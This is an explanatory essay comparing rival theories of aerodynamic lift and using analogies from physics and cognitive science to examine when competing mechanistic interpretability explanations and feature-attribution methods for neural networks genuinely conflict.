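Southwell's complaint points to a gap that all three calculations in the previous section share. Taha writes the steady, frictionless flow around a wing as

u = u₀ + Γu₁,

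where u₀ is the flow without circulation and u₁ is a purely circulating flow of unit strength. This satisfies the equations of motion for every value of Γ. It also keeps the air out of the wing and merges into the uniform stream far away. With Γ = 0, the flat plate has no lift. With 13.7 m²/s it has 840 newtons per metre, and with 20 it has 1,225. The three calculations agree with each other in every case, so none of them can identify the flow that a real wing produces.

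The traditional answer is the *Kutta condition*. Engineers choose the only value of Γ that lets the air leave the sharp trailing edge smoothly. At any other value, the air would flow around that edge at infinite speed. For the flat plate, the chosen value is the 13.7 m²/s used in the previous section.

Kutta had trouble with the flat plate. For an arched plate at zero angle, a single value of Γ removes the infinite speed at both edges, but no value does this for a tilted plate. Kutta chose to remove it at the rear edge and, as Taha recounts, delayed publishing the work for nearly eight years. The longer paper of 1910 spent more than ten of its roughly forty pages on rounding off the leading edge.

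Many textbooks use viscosity, the internal friction of air, to explain the Kutta condition. In McCabe's account, when air first starts to flow past a wing, it separates from the upper surface before the trailing edge. The flow sheds spinning air, called *starting vortices*, until the separation point has moved back to the edge. If the air comes from the left, these vortices turn anticlockwise and leave a clockwise circulation around the wing. This also answers the objection from Kelvin's theorem, since the two circulations cancel around a loop large enough to contain both.

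*World without Viscosity* (2026) concludes that a wing in air without viscosity would never acquire circulation, so ordinary flight would be impossible. Engineers could use jets to force air around the wing, but then a brick would fly as well as a wing, because the shape would hardly matter.

Taha disagrees that the Kutta condition is itself about viscosity. The condition only excludes flows with infinite speed, and an engineer can apply it without mentioning friction. Viscosity may still be necessary for the circulation to develop. To some extent, then, one side is explaining how the flow started and the other is explaining its final state.

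A broader condition goes back to work by G. I. Taylor in 1926. It requires that, in a steady flow, the layers of slowed air leaving the upper and lower surfaces carry equal and opposite amounts of spin into the wake. *Unsteady Thin-Airfoil Theory Revisited* (2026) treats the Kutta condition as a special case of this condition, and reports that the broader one holds even when some of the flow has separated from the wing. A further question is whether either condition holds while the flow is still changing.

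### A rival rule

In 2022 Cody Gonzalez and Haithem Taha proposed a different way to choose Γ, which they call the variational theory of lift. It takes its inspiration from a principle that Carl Friedrich Gauss published in 1829. A pendulum bob would fall straight down if no rod held it. With the rod in place, it accelerates in the way that departs least from free fall. Air without friction would move in straight lines at constant speed if it did not have to get around the wing and fill the space behind it. Taha therefore looks for the flow with the smallest total squared acceleration:

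S(Γ) = ½ ∫ ρ |(u · ∇)u|² dA.

Here (u · ∇)u is the acceleration of the air in a steady flow, and the integral covers the whole area around the wing. S is a fourth-degree polynomial in Γ. Setting its slope to zero gives three solutions, and the only real one is the predicted circulation. As the trailing edge becomes sharper, this circulation approaches Kutta's value.

David Peters and Robert Ormiston criticised the theory in the *AIAA Journal*. Washington University in St. Louis, where Peters works, called the original paper "splashy but mathematically dubious". In their main objection, Peters and Ormiston treat the part of the pressure that depends on Γ as an outside force acting on the air, like gravity on the pendulum. If they are right, Γ cancels out of the quantity to be minimised, and the rule cannot select anything.

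Taha replies that this pressure is like the force in the pendulum's rod. It only keeps the air from piling up or entering the wing, and its size is undetermined only because the circulation Γ is. Duraisamy, who belongs to neither camp, agrees with Taha about the pressure but disagrees that Gauss's principle selects the circulation. The principle takes the velocity at one instant as given and determines how it will change. In a steady flow the velocity does not change, whatever Γ is. Comparing flows with different values of Γ is therefore an extra assumption.

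This criticism seems right. Taha also concedes that applying the idea moment by moment to a changing flow would be "more faithful" to Gauss than the steady version. But an added assumption could still be a good one, and the Kutta condition is one too. In WashU's *Just keep flying*, Peters says, "We still want to get the Kutta condition from first principles". The choice between the rules has to depend largely on their predictions.

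### Where the predictions differ

A rounded trailing edge favours the variational theory. Without a sharp edge, there is no infinite speed to remove, so the Kutta condition cannot single out a value of Γ. Engineers usually apply it at the rearmost point anyway. Taha describes a test on a Zhukovsky aerofoil, a teardrop-shaped section, with a trailing-edge radius of one thousandth of the chord, or one millimetre on the one-metre wing. The variational theory predicts less circulation than Kutta's rule, and its predictions were consistently closer to the results of simulations with viscosity. In such simulations, slight rounding can reduce the lift of this kind of aerofoil by about 30% at an angle of only two degrees.

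The flat plate is harder for the theory. If both edges are perfectly sharp, the variational rule gives no lift at any angle, while Kutta's rule gives 840 newtons at five degrees. The variational rule gives zero because of a symmetry. Suppose air from the left meets the raised edge of the plate and produces an upward lift L. If the air reverses direction everywhere, the lift is still L upwards, because pressure depends on the square of the speed. But the air now meets the lowered edge first, as though the plate were tilted to minus five degrees, so the lift should also be L downwards, which is possible only if L is zero.

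Taha concludes from this that any consistent theory of steady flow without spin must give zero lift for such a plate. Kutta's rule avoids this conclusion because it applies only to the rear edge, so reversing the air changes which edge it applies to. The variational rule does not distinguish front from rear, because reversing every velocity leaves the squared accelerations the same.

Real flat plates do produce lift. Taha responds that no real plate has a perfectly sharp front edge, and that with a slightly rounded one both rules give nearly the same answer. This makes the prediction fit real plates, but only by making it depend on the rounding of the front edge, which Kutta's rule doesn't need to take into account.

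Because of the same symmetry, the variational rule, applied literally, predicts a downward force on an aerofoil flying backwards at angles where it would have lift flying forwards. Peters and Ormiston cite measurements on a common symmetrical aerofoil that show upward lift in both directions, and not dramatically less when it is reversed. Taha answers that the theory was never meant for this case, and that Kutta's does not cover it either, since the sharp edge is now at the front. That is a fair limit on both theories, but it also means that someone must decide which way round a wing should go before applying the variational rule.

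The rule's supporters have had some success beyond wings. For a rapidly spinning cylinder, an extended version predicts that the circulation is √(1 − 6/κ²) times its limiting value, where κ is the surface speed divided by the speed of the stream. At κ = 5 this is 87.2%, and an older calculation that includes viscosity gives 87.5%. In another extension, Taha and a colleague combined the rule with the still-air pocket of the discontinuity theory to predict where air breaks away from a cylinder. They predicted 83.7 degrees from the front, and a formula based on measurements gives 83.85. These results make the rule more plausible, though each required a new choice about which flows to compare.

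A fluid without viscosity would provide another test. In 1957 Craig and Pellam put a flat plate and an ellipse in superfluid helium, which can flow without friction, and found almost no lift. That result fits both the view that lift needs viscosity and the variational theory, which predicts no lift for those two shapes because their front and rear are alike. An ordinary aerofoil would be more informative. Musser and colleagues simulated one in a superfluid in 2019 and found lift that came in discrete steps, but the scale was so small that the usual theory of continuous fluids may not apply.

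On a wing with a sharp trailing edge and a rounded nose, Kutta's rule and the variational rule select the same circulation, so they give the same lift and the same velocity and pressure at every point. Measurements from pressure holes could settle the dispute between circulation and discontinuity because those theories disagreed about the air around a single wing. No measurement of the steady flow around a sharp-edged wing could decide between the two rules for Γ, so researchers have to change the wing or the fluid. Two explanations of a neural network could likewise agree on its outputs, and even on every internal value for the inputs tested, and still disagree about what produces them.

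## First check: what would count as a disagreement

Suppose a small network reads lists of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and reports whether a list contains every number exactly once. One researcher thinks the network checks for repeats. Another thinks it sorts the list and compares the result with the sequence 1 to 10. These explanations may not conflict. If "checks for repeats" means only that the answer depends on whether any number occurs more than once, sorting is one way of checking. But if it means that the network tallies the numbers and never sorts them, the researchers disagree.

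An experiment can't help researchers until they know whether their two explanations are equivalent or describe rival mechanisms. They first have to settle what each explanation is about, how much detail it gives and how closely it has to fit the network.

### Level, detail and precision

David Marr's three levels, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks, help with the first two. The *computational* level covers the goal, the *algorithmic* level covers the steps and how inputs and outputs are represented, and the *implementation* level covers the hardware.

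The list network's task is to recognise complete lists. Looking for repeats is enough, because ten numbers without a repeat must use up all ten values. This computational-level account holds whether the network sorts or tallies, and so does the implementation-level account, that the network multiplies matrices on a computer chip. Sorting and tallying differ only at the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything, in formal terms, about a network's implementation, which leaves mostly the algorithm to argue about.

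Two explanations at the algorithmic level may still differ only in detail. "The network sorts the list" and "the network sorts the list from largest to smallest" can both be true. A claim that the network sorts from smallest to largest would contradict the second but not the first. People who sum up an algorithm in a sentence tend to leave such details unspecified, so a colleague can easily see a conflict that nobody intended.

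Whether two explanations conflict can also depend on how much error the researchers tolerate. Suppose one explanation gives a neuron the value 1 whenever a list contains a repeat, and another gives it the value 0.9 plus 0.02 for each repeat. With between one and nine repeats, the second formula gives values from 0.92 to 1.08. If the researchers tolerate errors of 0.1, both explanations can fit the same measurements. If they tolerate only 0.01, at most one can.

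Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that researchers also have to choose how to measure precision. An explanation that fails on one list in a thousand has an average error of 0.1%, which may satisfy a researcher who wants to steer the network. But one who has to guarantee its behaviour would look at the worst case, where the explanation fails.

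### A definition of conflict

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, build these conditions into a definition. Two explanations are incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a simplification strategy but "posit different computational abstractions". A computational abstraction is an algorithm together with a map that links its variables to parts of the network. Their goal is to explain the input–output behaviour of a small trained network. The simplification strategy is the route from network to explanation. Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network.

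Once the goal and the strategy are fixed, two explanations can conflict if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues found many conflicts of both kinds in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

A disagreement about where a network does a calculation seems the milder of these, because the network could contain two working copies of it. Two explanations that locate sorting in different places could then both be true, and would be wrong only if they claimed that the network sorts nowhere else.

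The definition also does not specify when two abstractions are different. The stacked and split descriptions of an attention layer are the same claim by the rules of matrix multiplication, even though they look like different computations. Philosophers of physics have studied the corresponding question about physical theories for decades.

### One theory in different words

Newton's *Principia* appeared in Latin in 1687, in English in 1729 and in French in 1749, and nobody counts these as three theories. Weatherall (2018) uses this example in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* to introduce harder cases, in which the mathematics differs as well as the language.

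The usual minimum requirement for two theories to be equivalent is *empirical equivalence*, meaning that they have the same observable consequences. Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity predict nearly the same orbits for most planets but measurably different ones for Mercury, so they are different theories. Some philosophers in the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, including Hans Reichenbach, thought empirical equivalence was also sufficient. If a theory is only a tool for making predictions, there is nothing to disagree about when two theories make identical predictions.

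Quantum physics is a well-known problem for this view. Bohmian mechanics gives particles definite positions at all times, which the standard formulation does not. The two arguably predict the same result for every measurement, yet few people regard them as one theory, because they have different laws and differ on whether the world is deterministic.

In the 1970s Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine each proposed a stricter requirement, *mutual translation*. Every claim of either theory must be translatable into a claim of the other without making a true claim false. Glymour used a precise version from logic, in which two theories are equivalent if, once each is given definitions of the other's terms, exactly the same sentences can be proved from both. Weatherall reports that Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson later found serious faults in Quine's technical version and showed that repairing it to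 suit Quine's purpose turns it into Glymour's.

Family trees show why the translation has to work both ways. A theory whose only term is "parent" and a theory whose only term is "child" can each define the other's term, since x is a parent of y exactly when y is a child of x. The parent theory can also define "grandparent" as a parent of a parent, but a theory whose only term is "grandparent" can't define "parent", because a complete list of grandparents doesn't determine who anyone's parents are. Similarly, anyone who knows a network's steps can work out its outputs, but different steps can produce the same outputs.

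Glymour concluded that if two theories have the same observable consequences but make different claims about the world, at most one can be true. John Norton doubts that such pairs are common enough to matter. He argues that if no possible observation could separate two theories, they must be so closely related that either they are the same theory or one is clearly preferable, for example because the other contains unnecessary parts.

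That helps little when all we have is an output match, because Norton's argument concerns every possible observation. An output match covers only the outputs for inputs that somebody has tried, although researchers can also look inside the network. There may also be inputs to which one of the explanations doesn't apply. Weatherall notes that classical mechanics and electrodynamics seem to have no means of describing an electron's spin. Similarly, an explanation of how a network handles a list of ten numbers may have no consequences for a list of eleven, and this shouldn't be counted as agreement.

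### The parallel from mechanics

Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability may have to accept several explanations, as physics does. Their example is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions but which they describe as "ontologically incompatible", meaning that the formulations disagree about what exists.

Consider a weight of mass m that slides without friction at the end of a spring of stiffness k. Let q be its distance from the resting position, with a dot for each rate of change over time. Newton's law is mq̈ = −kq. Lagrange's method starts from the energy of motion minus the stored energy,

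L = ½mq̇² − ½kq²,

and applies the rule d/dt(∂L/∂q̇) = ∂L/∂q. The left side is mq̈ and the right side is −kq, which is Newton's law again. Hamilton's method replaces the speed with the momentum p = mq̇ and starts from the total energy,

H = p²/2m + ½kq².

Its two rules are q̇ = ∂H/∂p = p/m and ṗ = −∂H/∂q = −kq. Substituting p = mq̇ into the equation for ṗ again gives mq̈ = −kq.

The textbook *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves that the equations of Newton, Lagrange and Hamilton are equivalent for any number of particles whose forces come from a potential energy. For these systems, the equations look more like the three calculations of lift than like rival explanations, and "ontologically incompatible" seems too strong.

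Some philosophers nevertheless deny that the formulations are equivalent, because the mathematical spaces they use to describe a system differ in structure. The Lagrangian space is built from positions and speeds, the Hamiltonian space from positions and momenta. Jill North argued in 2009 that the Hamiltonian space has less structure, and that this is a reason to treat Hamiltonian mechanics as more fundamental. Erik Curiel (2014) also denied that the formulations are equivalent but favored the Lagrangian one. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) credits Barrett with connecting the question to the broader one of what structure a physical theory has. People who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the formulations are equivalent.

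The translation also has limits, because it requires recovering the speed from the momentum. For the spring this only means dividing by m, but for some other Lagrangians it is impossible. Anyone who claims that two descriptions are equivalent should therefore say which cases the claim covers, as should anyone who claims that an explanation fits a network.

These philosophers all agree about how the spring will move. Similarly, two interpretability researchers could translate every claim about a network between their two descriptions and still argue over which description is more basic. That argument could be worth having, but no intervention on the network would settle it.

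### Pictures, propositions and mimicry

In the 1970s, cognitive scientists faced a problem closer to the interpretability one when they tried to work out how people store what they see. Some thought the mind uses something like a picture, while others thought it uses abstract statements, or *propositions*, about lines, shapes and angles. Both sides tested their theories against behaviour, mainly answers and reaction times.

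Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that such tests could not succeed. A representation has no effect until some process operates on it, so an experiment can only test the two together. A theorist who assumes a different representation can therefore predict the same results by choosing different processes.

The proof is short. Suppose that in the picture theory, a process E encodes a stimulus S as a picture, T transforms the picture, and D turns the result into a response. The response is D(T(E(S))). Now suppose that a function f turns each picture into a set of propositions, that different pictures always yield different sets, and that f⁻¹ turns each set back into its picture. A propositional theory can use these processes:

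- encoding: f(E(S))
- transformation: turn the propositions back into a picture, apply T, and turn the result into propositions again
- response: turn the propositions back into a picture and apply D

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so the response is again D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. The mimic also goes through one state for each of the original's, so it can match reaction times.

Anderson works through an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, the mind turns a grid of dots by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright. In the propositional theory, the mind holds statements about the letter's lines and changes the number that gives the letter's angle by a small amount at each step. If each step covers 10 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds, both theories predict 240 milliseconds for turning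 a letter by 120 degrees. In the propositional theory, the mind never has to go back to a picture, because changing the number has the same effect as turning the picture.

Anderson points out that the picture theory needs an assumption about process to predict this result, just as the propositional theory does. The picture theory has to assume that the turning is slow and gradual, and it is no more arbitrary to assume that a number changes in the same way. Anderson's point is a reply to the objection that the picture theory predicted the result, while the propositional theory had to be adjusted to fit it.

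Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function links the states of the competing theories. The objection is reasonable, because behaviour can reveal that a representation loses information. Under a theory in which the mind stores only "an R, tilted", no process could recover the angle, so the theory could not mimic one in which the mind stores the angle too.

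Timing is another weak point, as Anderson partly concedes. The guaranteed version of the mimic has to translate, transform and translate back in the time the original takes for the transformation alone. Anderson assumes that it can work fast enough, but admits that better knowledge of the brain might rule this out. We already have that kind of knowledge about artificial networks. A network has a fixed number of layers, so an explanation that needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out is false, even if it predicts the outputs correctly.

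### Matching behaviour and running the same algorithm

Zenon Pylyshyn, who took the propositional side, distinguished two ways in which a model can match a mind. A *weakly equivalent* model gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and a *strongly equivalent* model also uses the same algorithm. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if each state in one corresponds to exactly one state in the other, and whenever one procedure moves between two states, the other moves between the corresponding two.

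Buller discusses an example from Owen Flanagan. A computer gives the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. So far it seems to copy its input, but for 6 it gives 126. An observer then guesses the rule

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

which correctly predicts 727 for an input of 7 and 2,528 for 8. But the programmer reveals that the last part of the program is not "+ n" but "+ (2n − n)". Flanagan would accept both rules as explanations, since no input could ever separate them.

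Buller disagrees. The rules are equivalent as ways to get the answer, but they are rival claims about what the computer does, because only the programmer's version calculates 12 and then subtracts 6 when the input is 6. Someone who could read the computer's memory could look for the 12. Researchers can look for intermediate values in a neural network in the same way, and interpretability depends on this.

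By Buller's definition, Anderson's mimic is strongly equivalent to the theory it copies, because their states correspond one to one and so do the steps between them. Anderson comes close to accepting this, and endorses the feeling that the distinction between two such models becomes "almost meaningless". Anyone who still thinks the mind uses pictures rather than propositions must then be making a claim about how the brain stores them, not only about the order of the steps.

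Anderson thought that opening the brain and seeing it work on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the matter, but that neuroscientists had nothing close to such direct evidence. Interpretability researchers have a complete record of a network's activations, but the activations are numbers, and researchers still have to decide which of them stand for a picture, a tally or a place in a sorted list.

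Simplicity doesn't settle the choice either. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people briefly saw up to six digits and then had to say whether another digit had been among them. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, so they seemed to scan their memory digit by digit. Stopping at a match would have been more efficient and made early digits quicker to find, but the digit's position made no difference, as though people always scanned to the end. Méloux and colleagues are also doubtful about choosing the smallest circuit, and ask whether one extra node is a reason to reject a completely different explanation.

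### Comparing every network that fits

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call a network an *implementation* of an explanation if the explanation fits it. They define two explanations as equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

Given this definition, researchers can ask before they run anything whether somebody could build a network that fits one explanation but not the other. Nobody could do so for the stacked and split descriptions of attention. Sorting and tallying do differ in this way, because a programmer could write a network that tallies and never orders anything. The same question distinguishes the two rules for circulation around a wing, which both fit a wing with a sharp trailing edge but predict different flows once the edge is rounded.

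In Sun and Toneva's formal version, two explanations are approximately equivalent if the *Hausdorff distance* between their sets of implementations is below a chosen limit. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other, where the distance between two networks is how far apart their internal values are. If the networks were points on a line, with one set at 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 1, 2 and 5, the Hausdorff distance would be 2, because the point at 5 is 2 away from the nearest point in the other set, 3.

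Whether two explanations disagree depends on what it takes for an explanation to fit a network. At one extreme, an explanation is a complete copy of the network, and only that network implements it. At the other, it is a single box that turns inputs into outputs, and its variables may correspond to parts of the network in any way, so every network with the right outputs implements it. Sun and Toneva therefore tie their definition to a stated level of detail, because it would otherwise be trivial.

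Nobody can list all the implementations of an explanation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They make variants of two networks by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. In each round they check whether one variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network than to those of the other network. Activations are closer if a linear transformation converts one set into the other with less error. If the networks share an algorithm, the variant from the same network should be closer only about half the time, and the score is 1. If it is always closer, the score is 0.

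They tested this on the ten-number list task. They wrote six algorithms by hand as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to distinguish them by their outputs.

| Networks compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Same algorithm | high |
| Different sorting algorithms | 0.43 on average |
| Sorting against counting | 0.01 on average |

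At a score of 0.43, the variant from the same network was closer nearly four times out of five, and at 0.01 it was almost always closer. The method separated the sorting algorithms from each other, but much less sharply than it separated sorting from counting. Whether two kinds of sorting are "the same algorithm" depends on the level of detail, so a graded score suits the question better than a yes or no.

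Sun and Toneva also compared language models on a task in which a sentence mentions John and Mary, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia family. The scores fit this pattern, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

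In a looser comparison, they measured how closely GPT-2's ordinary prediction of the next token resembles its way of identifying parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend more on grammar.

A high score from the method means that two networks probably share an algorithm, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. The right answer is certain only for the networks that Sun and Toneva built themselves. The method could also miss a similarity that no linear transformation captures, and it relies on correctly judging which components don't matter.

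It also compares two networks, whereas a researcher with two rival explanations usually has only one. The researcher could build a network for each explanation and compare both with the original, but differences in the new networks' design might make the result harder to interpret. The definition itself also leaves a gap, because two inequivalent explanations can share some implementations, and the network in question may be one of them. Sun and Toneva connect this overlap with the many conflicting explanations that Méloux and colleagues found.

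### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. A network that handles new inputs correctly must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and that regularity is in its internal structure before anyone looks for it. They call the ideal account of this structure the *ur-explanation* and argue that there is only one. A good explanation matches it step by step.

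The best argument for this view is that, without knowing the mechanism, people can trust a network only because it has been right before. If they know that it sorts the list, they have a reason to expect the right answer on a list that nobody has tried.

One objection comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own account of the limits of interpretability, where they accept that the best explanation depends on the researcher's purpose and prior assumptions. Their example is the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few simpler features. Anyone who uses one already assumes that such features exist and combine by addition. Two researchers with different assumptions could extract different features from the same network.

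This doesn't refute them. A street map and a contour map suit different purposes, and both can be accurate. But if two street maps put the same bridge in different places, at least one is wrong. Conflicting explanations that all pass the field's tests are a bigger problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the tests are too weak. They may be right, but then somebody has to find strong enough tests. Méloux and colleagues think this might be impossible, partly because the computations are so hard.

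The alternative is the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about a method for finding an algorithm's variables inside a network. Critics objected that the method's interventions can activate *dormant pathways*, routes the network does not normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it, which would be enough on the pragmatic view.

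Anderson tended toward a similar view about the mind. No model then came close to accounting for the known results on imagery, and Anderson thought building one was a better use of time than choosing between pictures and propositions. Such a model can still fail a test, and if it does, every model that makes the same predictions fails too.

The pragmatic standard of "predict and control" is incomplete without a range of inputs. For example, the explanation that the sparse network counts brackets predicts its outputs well on short Python lists but not on long ones. A pragmatist can fairly answer that this explanation failed to predict. But the failure only became clear when somebody tried long lists, and the reason to try them came from the rival account of the mechanism.

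In many cases the two views recommend the same thing. If two explanations agree about every output and every possible intervention, no experiment could help either side choose between them. If they disagree about an intervention that matters, both sides should want to try it. The views recommend different things when the explanations differ only outside the conditions that a researcher currently cares about. Someone who just wants to correct short lists can stop there, but someone who has to vouch for a network on unforeseen inputs cannot, because nobody can say in advance which conditions will matter.

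## Second check: derive both explanations from the same network

When a bank's network turns down a loan, one program may rank the applicant's salary as the main reason and another the applicant's debts, even if both programs are free of bugs and have access to the same network. To find out whether the two rankings are conflicting descriptions of the network, a researcher can write out what each program calculates and derive both rankings from the network.

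An *attribution* is a score for how much each input contributed to an output. Attribution is the closest parallel in interpretability to the calculations of lift, because many attribution methods start from the same function and theorems connect them. But the lift calculations all gave 840 newtons, whereas attribution methods often give different scores.

### Four methods and one product

Consider a tiny network that multiplies its two inputs, f(x, y) = xy. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6.

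*Leave-one-out*, or occlusion, measures how far the output drops when one input is replaced with a *baseline* value, often zero. Removing either x or y drops the output from 6 to 0, so each scores 6.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the output's slope for that input, meaning how fast the output rises as that input rises and the other stays fixed. At (2, 3) the slope for x is 3, because each extra unit of x adds 3 to the product, so the result for x is 3 × 2 = 6. The slope for y is 2, so the result for y is 2 × 3 = 6.

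*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The line from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points (2α, 3α). The slope for x at each point is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the score for x is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for y averages 1, so the score for y is 3 × 1 = 3.

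*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. For a network, start from the baseline, put in the true inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the output, and average over every possible order. If x goes in first, the output stays at 0, and y then raises it to 6. If y goes in first, x gets the 6. Each averages 3. With n inputs, the score for input i is

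φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their true values. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two methods give (6, 6), two give (3, 3), and all four calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures how much the output drops when one input is removed. Removing either input reduces the product from 6 to 0, so each scores 6 and the scores add up to 12. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the whole change in output, measured from the baseline, across the inputs, so their scores must add up to 6, a property known as *completeness*.

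No pair of scores could predict both the effect of removing either input alone and the effect of removing both together. The first would require each score to be 6, and the second would require the two scores to add up to 6. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. The methods it compares, which include all of these except Shapley values, predict the effect of removing every set of inputs only if the network behaves linearly, and in that case they all give the same scores.

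For the linear function f(x, y) = ax + by with a baseline of zero, all four methods attribute ax to x and by to y, because the slopes are constant and neither input affects what the other contributes. With a nonzero baseline (x′, y′), gradient times input still gives ax and by, but the other three methods give a(x − x′) and b(y − y′).

Real networks are rarely so simple. Ancona and colleagues used integrated gradients and leave-one-out to score how much each pixel of a handwritten zero mattered to a network's output. Only integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit. They then deleted pixels in order of score, starting with the highest. Deleting leave-one-out's top pixels changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting those ranked by integrated gradients changed it more. The middle pixels may matter a lot together even though each matters little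 by itself.

Other pairs of methods measure even more different things. Ancona and colleagues imagine someone whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first contributes most of the final capital. Someone who saw only the two rankings could easily think they conflict.

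One method can also give an input a score of zero while another gives it a large score. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where *ReLU* keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives 0, while integrated gradients starting from x = 0 gives 1. Raising x further would not change the output, but lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

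### Moving the baseline

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give equal scores for the product xy from any baseline, but the scores depend on which baseline it is:

| Baseline | Score for x | Score for y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the first three rows, changing the baseline shifts credit between x and y, much as changing the shape of the control volume shifted lift between momentum and pressure. From (2, 0), only y has to change to reach the input, so y gets all the credit. In the last row, moving the baseline to (1, 1) also changes the total credit, because the output there is already 1. This has no parallel in the lift case, where every control volume around the wing gave the same total lift.

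Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call a similar pair of results "disagreement without error". Each set of scores compares the input with something different. For the refused loan, comparing the applicant with someone who has no income could produce a different ranking from comparing them with an average applicant, and both rankings would be correct.

But some baselines suit a question better than others. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the natural baseline for recognising objects. Under their formula, a pixel that is already black then scores zero however much the network relies on it, so much of a black cat in a photograph would score zero. Sarpong and Commey think a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They also report earlier work in which switching from a zero to an average baseline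 reversed the sign of most scores. This can happen even in a linear network, where an input of 0.2 with a positive weight has a positive score when compared with 0 and a negative score when compared with 0.5.

The size of the removed piece also affects the scores. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced scores concentrated on the main subject. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines such choices for networks that detect floods in radar images and counts the resulting differences as disagreement within a single method.

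### Theorems that connect the methods

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers proved that many attribution methods are closely related. Some of these results are exact equivalences, like the one between the lift calculations. For example, Ancona and colleagues studied a version of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the network's output back layer by layer. At each neuron, it multiplies by the neuron's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. So if every neuron is a ReLU, LRP gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input, though the two procedures look different. The equivalence can fail with other kinds of neuron.

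They also found that *DeepLIFT*, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value at the baseline, usually approximates integrated gradients well. The approximation breaks down in networks that multiply activations together.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected six methods by treating an explanation as a simpler model of the network. The simpler model starts from a constant and adds a fixed score for each input that is present. One of the six is *LIME*, which hides random parts of an input and fits such a model to the resulting outputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

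- The scores and the constant add up to the network's output.
- A missing input scores zero.
- If a network changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score does not fall.

The proof assumes a baseline, which specifies what a missing input looks like. It therefore singles out one method for each baseline, but doesn't determine which baseline to use.

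For the product xy, the simpler models make it clear where each method's scores are accurate. The last two columns give the outputs that the scores predict, with the constant chosen so that both models are right about the full input:

| Inputs present | Network | Shapley values (3, 3) | Leave-one-out (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| y only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −6 |

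Leave-one-out is right when at most one input is missing. Shapley values are right when both inputs are present or both are missing. A model that only adds scores can't be right in all four rows, because the effect of x depends on y.

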